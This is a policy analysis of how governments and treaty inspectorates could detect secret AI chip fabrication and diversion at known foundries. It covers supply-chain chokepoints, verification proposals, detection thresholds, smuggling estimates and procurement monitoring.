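# Detecting secret AI chip production and the diversion of chips at known factories

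## How AI chips are made and what counts as illicit production

AI chips are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic that large AI models run on. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them, so the chips are one of the few parts of AI development that a government can hope to count. The United States restricts exports of the chips and of the machines that make them. Several groups of researchers have proposed going further, with international agreements under which states would report their AI chips and chip factories and foreign inspectors would check the reports.

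Under both policies, anyone who can obtain chips without the monitor's knowledge escapes the rules, however well the monitor tracks the chips it knows about. The monitor may be a government that enforces its own export rules or an international inspectorate that enforces a treaty. The hidden chips might come from an unreported factory, or from a known one that under-reports its output or serves a customer it should have turned away. A monitor's options depend a good deal on how chips are made.

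### From design to server

Nvidia's H100 is a useful chip to follow because its computing power is also a unit of measurement, the H100-equivalent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts that power at 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. One article of the treaty deals with chip factories.

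Nvidia designs the H100 but does not manufacture it. Its engineers produce files that describe the circuit layer by layer, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, uses those files to make the chip. As of November 2025, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A monitor has little to observe at the design step, because a design is only data and a team can work on it in any office building.

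A chip's design first takes physical form as a set of photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the chip. An advanced processor needs dozens of masks, which together cost millions of dollars, and the largest foundries make their own. Each design needs its own set, so a fab (any factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) cannot switch to a secret product without first obtaining masks for it.

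The fab then starts a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project the mask pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the film, and repeat similar steps for the next layer. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps and around three months. The projection step, lithography, limits how fine the pattern can be. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

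Fabricating advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory) is the narrowest part of the chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced ones. Most AI chips are made on versions of its 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run. (Nanometre labels now name generations of technology rather than physical dimensions, with smaller numbers for denser chips.) The main exception is China, where the foundry SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The situation in China is the most likely to have changed much since November 2025.

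When the wafer is finished, test equipment touches each chip on it, called a die, with fine probes and records which ones work. The share that work is the yield. A saw then separates the dies, and the failed ones are scrapped. A wafer holds hundreds of phone processors but only several dozen AI processors, because an AI processor is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

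To become an AI chip, a working die needs memory that can supply it with data fast enough. For most AI chips, this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the processor. HBM comes from different fabs than the processor does. The compute forecast behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario, lists three makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base with very dense wiring. TSMC is also the leading company at this step. After a final test, electronics manufacturers build the chips into servers, often with eight H100s in each. Many firms can assemble servers, so this stage is less concentrated than the earlier ones.

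The same production lines make both AI chips and phone chips, so a fab that produces AI chips looks the same to a monitor as one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues argue that the chips themselves are easy to tell apart, because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. That seems right for finished chips, but HBM is added only at the packaging stage, so a bare die leaving the fab lacks the more obvious of these two features.

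### Whose rules

Whether a chip is illicit depends on whose rules apply.

Under export controls, one government restricts what its own companies, and foreign companies that use its technology, may sell to certain customers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls and keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The chips need not be illegal in the country that makes them. When SMIC makes a processor for Huawei, neither company breaks Chinese law, and China has not promised to report it to anyone. The US government would object to a machine, spare part or service that reached the plant without a licence, or to a foreign foundry that served a listed customer.

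In this setting the monitor has no right of entry, so American officials can visit a Chinese fab only if Beijing lets them. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, found that gaps in servicing rules and in checks after sale let Chinese fabs keep restricted tools running, and that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions. The monitor's one real advantage is that many of the suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, where governments can demand their records.

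*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Five need little or no access from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. An export-control monitor has to rely on methods like these. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy unilateral ways to monitor AI computing power, which suggests that the existing ones are not yet good enough.

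Under an international agreement, states would report their chip plants and admit inspectors, which would allow the fab inspections that Wasil and colleagues place among the methods that depend on access. Any unreported production would be illicit, whoever the customer was. No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the one they propose does not exist. It is also unclear how an agreement would include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which most states do not recognise. The MIRI draft relies on a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

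### Routes to a hidden chip

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement under which states report all their cutting-edge AI chips, with locations and unique identifiers, and all the machines that make them. An appendix considers how a state could cheat. A state cannot produce chips secretly if it truthfully reports every site that contains chip-making machines, every machine at those sites and every chip the machines make. To cheat, it must falsify at least one of these three reports, and each corresponds to one of Baker's three production routes. Experience with export controls adds a fourth route.

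| Route | What stays hidden | Baker's countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reported output at a known fab | Some of the chips that the reported machines make | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; checks on purchases of materials; continuous monitoring of what leaves the site |
| Unreported machines at a known fab | The machines, perhaps in a concealed room | Inspections for such machines; checks of the building against its reported layout; checks on purchases; monitoring of what enters and leaves |
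| A secret fab | The whole plant | Satellites and other national means; monitoring of suppliers' sales; short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspect sites |
| An order under a false name | The real customer | None specific to this route |

In the false-name route, a front company orders chips from a legitimate foundry and passes them to a forbidden user. TSMC dies have ended up in Huawei's AI chips this way. Only the name on the order is false, so the plant, the machines and the number of wafers can all be on record.

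Baker had less reason to worry about this because the agreement in that appendix would require every chip to have a reported location, whoever bought it. A false buyer's name would therefore not be enough to hide a chip. Export controls, by contrast, depend on the buyer's identity, so a lie about the buyer defeats them. But foundries can ship dies before packaging, so an agreement that only tracked finished, numbered chips could miss dies diverted earlier.

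Smuggling finished chips after sale is separate from illicit production. The factory makes a lawful product for a lawful buyer and reports it correctly, and someone later moves it to a forbidden place. Baker covers this under separate headings, such as removal from data centres, diversion in transit and false claims that old chips have been destroyed. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise treats large-scale smuggling and Huawei's production with SMIC as separate tasks for American policy.

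Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Perfect monitoring of every fab in the world would still have missed a large number of chips. The reason to monitor production as well is that a fab can keep making chips for many years, while each chip is typically useful for only a few, as Scher and colleagues point out.

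### Correct and complete

An inspector must check whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. The IAEA uses the same terms in its work on nuclear material.

Suppose a state reports that it has four fabs and that one of them started 20,000 wafers last month. Inspectors can check that figure by visiting the fab. They may miscount, or the operator may deceive them, but they know which site to inspect. It is much harder to check that the state has reported all its fabs, because visits to those four can't rule out a fifth somewhere else.

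A declaration is incorrect if it under-reports a fab's output and incomplete if it leaves out a secret fab. Unreported machines at a known fab fall somewhere between the two, because the declaration omits them but inspectors know which site to search. An order placed under a false name is also an incorrect declaration, but one the customer makes to the foundry. Under export controls, the paperwork for that order may be the closest thing to a declaration that the monitor ever gets.

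Baker recounts that the IAEA's original nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities, which are easier to check, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The undeclared programmes were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close despite inspections, and the shock led governments to strengthen the system a great deal. Under the later Additional Protocols, inspectors investigate suspect sites far more readily, often on a tip from a national intelligence agency.

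Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. This is encouraging, but an undetected secret plant would not appear in the record, and there have been few serious attempts to evade the system.

States would have to decide how certain they need to be that all chips are accounted for. This is a political choice, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists it among the options and tradeoffs they would face. Baker asks for good assurance that there are not many hidden chips, rather than proof that there are none.

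### What the main proposals would monitor

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating computing power by tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to detect, and that better methods of distributed training will let many small sites work as one large one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. Inspectors would establish where the chips are at some starting point, either from states' own reports and site visits or by monitoring the fabs, and would then track them. A chip missed at the starting point may never be recorded, which is why monitoring the factory matters so much.

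Wasil and colleagues focus mainly on detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs, and fab inspections are one of the ten methods they discuss. Inspectors could put an upper bound on a plant's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. They could also check for EUV machines to learn what generation of chip the plant could make, and take sample chips partway through production to look for any features the agreement required. The obvious way for a state to cheat is to conceal extra capacity. Wasil and colleagues list this evasion but don't work out an answer to it, and they call their paper an initial step.

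The MIRI draft covers production most extensively. Under its Article VI, a technical body coordinates the monitoring of key inputs and of every plant that makes or could make AI chips. Monitoring covers the fabrication of processors and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly. It then follows each chip through sale and transfer until it is installed in a "covered chip cluster" that the state has declared to the technical body. The draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Production must stop wherever monitoring is not feasible, and can resume once it is.

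Member states could trade AI chips among themselves with a presumption of approval. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, because Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. For a similar reason, the Council could cap the world's annual output of AI chips. If monitoring did not work, they would fall back on banning all new AI chips, but someone would still have to check that fabs were making only other kinds.

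The draft leaves the monitoring methods, and the exact definition of an AI chip plant, to annexes that do not yet exist. The definition matters because the draft counts as "advanced" any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better, a generation that dates from around 2011. The fabs that could "potentially" make some sort of AI chip therefore far outnumber the two or three plants that make most of today's AI chips. The rule that halts unmonitored production can only bind plants that the technical body knows about.

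Scher and colleagues are optimistic because they consider the supply chain "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", though they grant that China has an emerging chain of its own. That exception deserves more weight than a caveat, because China is both the state that export-control monitors worry about most and the one with the strongest reason to build a second chain. The export controls themselves are a good part of that reason.

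The most recent proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, tell the few designers and factories (Nvidia and Huawei, TSMC, Intel and SMIC) to ship only to licensed customers, and send in auditors and inspectors. Astral Codex Ten calls this easy, which may well be true for the listed companies, since both governments already have a great deal of power over them. It would not be easy for a fab missing from the list, because each government would have to either trust the other's assurance that no such fab exists or search for one itself.

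## How much hidden production would matter

A government searching for secret fabs first has to decide the smallest fab it needs to find, because methods that would detect a plant starting 50,000 wafers a month may be useless against one starting 500. It also has to decide how quickly it needs to find the fab, since there is little point in finding it after its chips have trained a prohibited model. Without both numbers, the government can't judge whether annual audits are frequent enough or whether it can accept a method that misses small plants.

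### The nuclear inspectors' two numbers

For nuclear inspectors, the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20 percent. The figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not critical masses.

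The deadline comes from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These worst-case estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary factories, tested the processes and finished the rest of the device.

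To meet their goal at each facility, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity over an accounting period, even a little at a time. They must also check often enough to rule out the removal of that much all at once. The IAEA's plans for individual states can also require a certain probability of detection.

There is no agreed threshold for how much hidden AI chip production would matter, and the main proposals don't set one. Wasil and colleagues say that detection should come before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage, but they give no number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives no precise figure for "large-scale" computing, because a figure could suggest that some specific quantity is known to matter especially.

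That caution is reasonable. A state with half the plutonium needed for a bomb has no bomb, but a developer with half as many chips can still train a somewhat smaller model, or train the same one more slowly. Any limit on how much hidden production to tolerate is therefore partly a political choice, as it has been in past arms control. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, describes the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Washington and Moscow each had a number of inspections in mind. Those numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

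The idea of a conversion time applies more easily to chips. Finished AI chips need only servers, a building and power. Bare dies also need memory and packaging, and a blank wafer takes about three months to process into dies. So a monitor should check stocks of finished chips more often than stocks of wafers, much as the IAEA treats plutonium metal as more urgent than spent fuel.

### From wafers to chips

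A monitor who counts wafers needs to convert them into chips. The usual approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off, which are a larger share of the total when the dies are large.

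The H100's die measures 814 mm². A 300 mm wafer has the area of 86.8 such dies, but about 23.4 are lost at the edge, which leaves about 63. If 80 percent of them work, a wafer yields about 50 chips, so 100,000 chips require about 2,000 wafers. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month starts that many in three days.

The 80 percent yield is a fairly generous assumption. CSIS estimates that 41.5 percent of dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 3,800 wafers. Defects fall at random across the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Apple's much smaller phone processor had a yield above 90 percent on the same process at roughly the same defect rate. But Nvidia can sell more than the defect-free share, because it designs its chips so that it can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest.

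### A small secret fab

Suppose a state builds a secret plant that starts 2,000 wafers a month on a 7 nm process and makes copies of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best-documented Chinese AI chip. Each 910C contains two processor dies of 665.61 mm². CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, and the dies-per-wafer formula gives the same number.

The plant starts 160,000 dies a month. At 30 percent yield, 48,000 of them work, enough for 24,000 chips. According to CSIS's industry sources, about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, which leaves 18,000. If each has 0.6 of an H100's computing power, the plant makes 10,800 H100-equivalents a month, or about 130,000 a year.

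Yield is the input experts dispute most. In early 2025, CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield on these dies at 20 percent, while the Financial Times reported 40 percent. CSIS suspects that the newspaper's sources counted dies that worked only at reduced performance. The 30 percent figure is the midpoint of the two estimates. SMIC's yield has probably risen since then, but a secret plant might not match it, because engineers improve yield by making many chips and a secret plant would make few.

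The 0.6 figure is also open to question. It reflects DeepSeek's reported evaluation of the 910C for inference (running finished models), and DeepSeek found the chip unattractive for training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) uses the chip's rated peak speed at 8-bit precision and gets a higher figure, converting 650,000 chips into about 499,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.77 each.

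| Yield | Finished chips a year | H100-equivalents at 0.6 | H100-equivalents at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72,000 | 43,000 | 55,000 |
| 20% | 144,000 | 86,000 | 111,000 |
| 30% | 216,000 | 130,000 | 166,000 |
| 40% | 288,000 | 173,000 | 221,000 |
| 50% | 360,000 | 216,000 | 276,000 |

Each percentage point of yield adds about 4,300 H100-equivalents a year at the lower conversion rate. An inspector who knew exactly how many wafers the plant started would still be unsure of its output by a factor of two or more.

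All of this assumes the operator can get enough high-bandwidth memory, which is currently the scarcer input. That is probably the right assumption for setting a threshold, since the IAEA likewise assumes that a state has the other things it needs.

### Compared with China's known supply

Two thousand wafers a month is a small number by Chinese standards. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025, with a target of 50,000 by the end of that year. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, a figure they call conservative. They expect 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The secret plant's 2,000 wafers would be about 3 percent of the 2026 figure.

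Estimates of how many finished AI chips China would make in 2025 vary widely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, collects several. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues think the 200,000 figure is far too low, and estimate Huawei's shipments alone at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024.

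McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis for a 2025 figure of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, limited by a memory shortage. This is hard to reconcile with the 805,000. Patel and colleagues give a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but as a forecast for 2026 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, so McGuire may have attached it to the wrong year.

Some of the remaining conflict is probably about where the dies came from. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made and Huawei obtained in breach of export controls; CSIS's sources said more than 2 million. Even the high estimate of Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 would have required only about 2 million dies, not counting those lost in packaging. TSMC's dies could therefore account for all of those shipments, and McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies. If so, a low estimate of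 what Chinese fabs produced and a high estimate of what Huawei shipped could both be right.

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts 1.25 million Ascends since early 2024. Patel and colleagues give a similar figure of 1.3 million for 2024 and 2025 together, though the two counts may share some sources. Ascends and chips from other Chinese designers together come to about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

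The forecasts are even further apart. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei to make 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 without foreign memory, while McGuire forecasts a million in his middle scenario and two million in his aggressive one. Even in the aggressive scenario, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

At 30 percent yield, the secret plant would make 216,000 chips a year, more than the Commerce Department expected all of China to make in 2025. Both figures can be right, because memory limits how many dies become chips and phone processors take up much of SMIC's capacity. A plant that processes few wafers can therefore still make a large number of AI chips if it makes nothing else.

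Smuggling is a much bigger source of chips than such a plant would be. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which is about 3 percent of the world's total and equals five years of the plant's output. Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. The first starts from allegations in indictments and the press, then corrects for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000.

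Both methods rest on weak evidence. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total, and neither had been proven when Epoch AI wrote. The central guess, that investigators detect 25 percent of diversion, is based on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, mainly because it assumes that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell models. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

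A monitor would not notice the plant just by adding up the world's chips. The total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, and a year of the plant's output is less than 1 percent of that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to argue that roughly a million chips have no identifiable owner, and the plant's output would be hidden among them. (The paper calls the units chips, but its total of 20.2 million matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also notes that a small fraction of all AI computing power could fall within a verification system's margin of error.

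China's national total is no more helpful. ChinaTalk estimates it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article works backwards from the computing that Chinese AI models need and also arrives at 2.8 million. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the article calculates a need of about 558,000 and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet is only 20 percent utilised. Assuming 40 percent would halve the estimate.

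### The purpose of the rule

Whether 130,000 H100-equivalents a year is a lot depends on what the rule is meant to prevent.

US export controls aim to keep China's AI computing power well behind America's. For that goal, the hidden plant is a secondary problem. It would add about 5 percent a year to China's total, while smuggling brought in perhaps 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. Officials with limited staff would do better to focus on smuggling, unless they had reason to think there were several such plants.

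Under a treaty that had ended smuggling and put every declared chip under inspection, the same plant could be a violator's entire supply. The thresholds in treaty proposals give some idea of how much hidden production would be too much. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate these thresholds, which apply to clusters of chips or to training runs rather than to fabs. Two of the proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, limit computing speed, which can be converted into a number of H100s at 16-bit precision. A US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, also capped advanced chip imports for most countries at about 50,000 H100s each for 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

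| Rule | Approximate limit in H100-equivalents | Secret plant's output needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: clusters that states must declare | 16 | 3 wafers, or about an hour |
| *A Narrow Path*: prohibited computing speed | 10,000 | 1 month |
| US import cap for one country, 2025–27 | 50,000 | Under 5 months |
| *Keep the Future Human*: prohibited computing speed | 100,000 | Just over 9 months |

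The limit that Scher and colleagues set for clusters can't also be the target for finding fabs, since no inspectorate will ever account for a country's chip production to within three wafers. The limit is demanding even for clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that 100 high-end gaming processors, which anyone can buy, have the computing power of 33 H100s. An agreement with a very low limit on clusters would need a separate, much larger threshold for hidden production, and would have to admit that some production below that threshold would go unnoticed.

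Four of the proposals also limit the total computation in a training run, so the number of hidden chips that would matter depends on how long they could run undetected. The MIRI draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at 10²⁷. If chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, a year's output from the secret plant would cross the lower limit in under six hours and the higher one in about seven and a half months. But 100 H100s could also cross the lower limit in ten months. To enforce that limit, a monitor would have to find a small stock of chips within months and a large one within hours.

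The deadline for detecting the plant itself is counted from when it starts its first wafer. If the first wafers take three months to finish, the plant would reach 10,000 H100-equivalents about four months after starting and 50,000 after about eight, not counting packaging time. An annual inspection could come after both dates.

A plant that passed its deadline unnoticed would keep adding to the stock. IFP reports that AI chips have been used to train leading models for roughly four years. Over that time, the plant would accumulate about 520,000 H100-equivalents. After that, new chips would mostly replace obsolete ones.

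### Why the number must keep changing

A threshold for AI chips would go out of date much faster than one for plutonium, because eight kilograms of plutonium will still make the same bomb in ten years. Whether the chip threshold became too strict or too loose would depend on how the rule stated it.

If the rule sets its threshold as a number of chips, that threshold must fall as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 40,000 B200s have about as much as 100,000 H100s. A threshold in wafers has the same problem, since a newer process fits more computing power onto each wafer. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this problem but doesn't settle what the threshold should be.

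If the rule is meant to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, its threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. Each year, developers need about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CSIS cites. At that rate, a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. The advances in distributed training that Scher and Thiergart worry about are another reason to lower it.

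If a rule is meant to keep a rival behind the leaders, the threshold for worrying about hidden production rises as the leaders grow. McGuire reports that the computing power behind leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If 50,000 H100-equivalents was a worrying amount in one year, the same share of a leading effort would be 210,000 the next. An export-control monitor can therefore ignore larger and larger plants, as long as the leaders keep growing. A treaty that stopped the leaders from growing would remove this reason to raise the threshold, but improving algorithms would still be a reason to lower it.

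Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". As thresholds fall, they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before controls on fabs do, because even a small fab is bigger and easier to find than the data centres that would matter at the same threshold. They also judge that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, given the size and complexity it would need. Even if they are right, the plant in the example makes older chips on a 7 nm process, and a month of its output would still exceed the limit in *A Narrow Path*.

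## Tracking machines, materials and memory

The hidden plant in the example would add too few chips to show up in a worldwide count, but its operator would still have to equip and supply it. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025. Some come from only one or two companies in the world. Procurement monitoring tracks what those companies sell and to whom. Baker lists it among nuclear inspectors' methods that work beyond declared facilities, so it can point to an unreported plant.

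### From purchases to wafers

The monitor starts with a list of what a fab can't run without, then obtains the suppliers' sales and service records. An international inspectorate could get these records only under a treaty that requires the suppliers to hand them over. The monitor uses the records to estimate how many wafers each buyer could process, then compares the estimate with what the buyer has declared. If the buyer has declared nothing, the monitor has to find out what the purchases were for.

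Lithography machines allow the most direct estimate. A 7 nm fab without EUV relies on immersion scanners, DUV machines that project the pattern through a thin layer of water to print finer lines. Even these can't print the finest 7 nm patterns in one go, so the fab exposes the same layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning. The number of wafers that one scanner can support is roughly:

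wafers per month ≈ (wafers exposed per hour × hours per month) ÷ exposures per wafer

If a scanner exposes an average of 150 wafers an hour over all 730 hours of the month, and each wafer must pass through it 50 times, the scanner can support about 2,200 wafers a month. These are round numbers for illustration, and an inexperienced plant would process fewer. Still, the hidden plant could probably manage with one or two immersion scanners, plus some older "dry" machines for the coarser layers.

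That is very few machines to look for. ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, the same as in 2025, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian news report. In 2024, 70 percent of the immersion scanners it sold went to China. If it sold about 130 that year too, Chinese buyers received about 90. If all 90 were used for 7 nm chips, they would support nearly 200,000 wafers a month, more than three times the capacity that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2026. Most of the machines surely make older chips or memory. But a monitor who knew only the sales total could not tell whether one or two of them were at a secret factory.

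Looking for combinations of purchases should work better. Even a small fab needs at least one of nearly every kind of tool, though many would sit idle for part of the day. A buyer with no known fab would stand out if it acquired a full set. Each supplier sees only its own sales, so someone would have to pool all the suppliers' records. Research institutes buy similar sets, so they would cause some false alarms.

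### What a monitor can learn from each purchase

| Input | Main suppliers | Specific to advanced chips? | What a sale indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | Yes | The buyer can make the most advanced chips |
| Immersion scanners | ASML, with Nikon far behind | Partly; older chips and memory need them too | An upper limit on wafers |
| Etching and deposition tools | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, several Chinese firms | Mostly not | The rough size of a plant |
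| Inspection tools | KLA, with a few competitors | Mostly not | A plant is trying to raise its yield |
| Spare parts and service visits | Usually the machine's maker | As specific as the machine | Where a machine is and whether it runs |
| Photomasks | The largest foundries' own shops; a few independent firms | Yes, for the finest layers | A new design is going into production |
| Photoresist | A few firms, mostly Japanese | Yes, for immersion and EUV grades | Roughly how much a plant is printing |
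| Special gases | Many firms in many countries | No | Little on its own |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; CXMT in China is starting | Yes, to AI chips | An upper limit on finished chips |

The House Select Committee calls most etching and deposition tools "node-agnostic", meaning that a fab can use the same machine for advanced or old chips. The very cold etching tools that the newest flash memory requires are among the exceptions, and Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make them. Patel and colleagues expect AMEC, a Shanghai company, to take the Chinese market for more mature etching tools whatever Western governments do.

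Service records are probably more useful than sales records. A sales record gives the address where a machine was delivered, perhaps ten years ago, while the engineer who repairs it knows where it is today and can often see what is installed around it. If ASML has sold a scanner and never serviced it, the monitor should ask whether the owner has scrapped it, put it in storage or found someone else to maintain it.

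It is less certain how badly a fab needs its suppliers' engineers. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala claimed that a complete American cut-off, covering every tool with any US content, would leave existing Chinese fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months", but no one has tried this. SMIC still makes 7 nm chips even though Americans have needed a licence to service advanced Chinese fabs since 2022. However, Dutch and Japanese firms face fewer restrictions, and ASML has a repair centre in Beijing.

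The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend restrictions to the servicing of immersion scanners. It names SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers, and bin.ua reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026. It was still a proposal in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. A servicing ban might slow the fabs, but it would also deprive the monitor of its best source of information about them. A treaty inspectorate would want the servicing to continue and the engineers to report what they find.

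Photomasks are a good sign of a new chip design but a poor measure of production volume, because the same set can print a hundred wafers or many thousands. A foundry with its own mask shop has no mask purchases for a monitor to observe, so the monitor would have to track the electron-beam machines that write the masks. Very few firms make these machines, chiefly IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan.

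Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, is the most useful chemical to track. A fab uses some for every exposure and can't store it for years, so its purchases should rise and fall with its output. Arena's *Stealing Like a State*, an essay on industrial espionage, says that Japanese firms dominate the supply and that ultra-pure fluoropolymers (the plastics used to handle corrosive chemicals) come from Germany and the United States, but it gives no market shares. The House Select Committee reports that a Chinese company called Cornerstone began producing photoresist in 2022, but doesn't say whether this photoresist is good enough for immersion scanners. A secret plant could also get its supply from a declared fab that ordered slightly more than it needed. The extra needed for 2,000 wafers a month might look like ordinary waste.

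### What sales to China show

The House Select Committee has carried out the most thorough public study of suppliers' records. Over 11 months it obtained sales data from ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. In their 2024 financial years, these five earned $38 billion in China, which was 39 percent of their revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that Tokyo Electron depended on China most, for 44 percent of its revenue, while ASML and Applied Materials each earned 36 percent of theirs there.

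Revenue understates the number of machines, because China buys ASML's cheaper models. By units, China's share of ASML's lithography sales was:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

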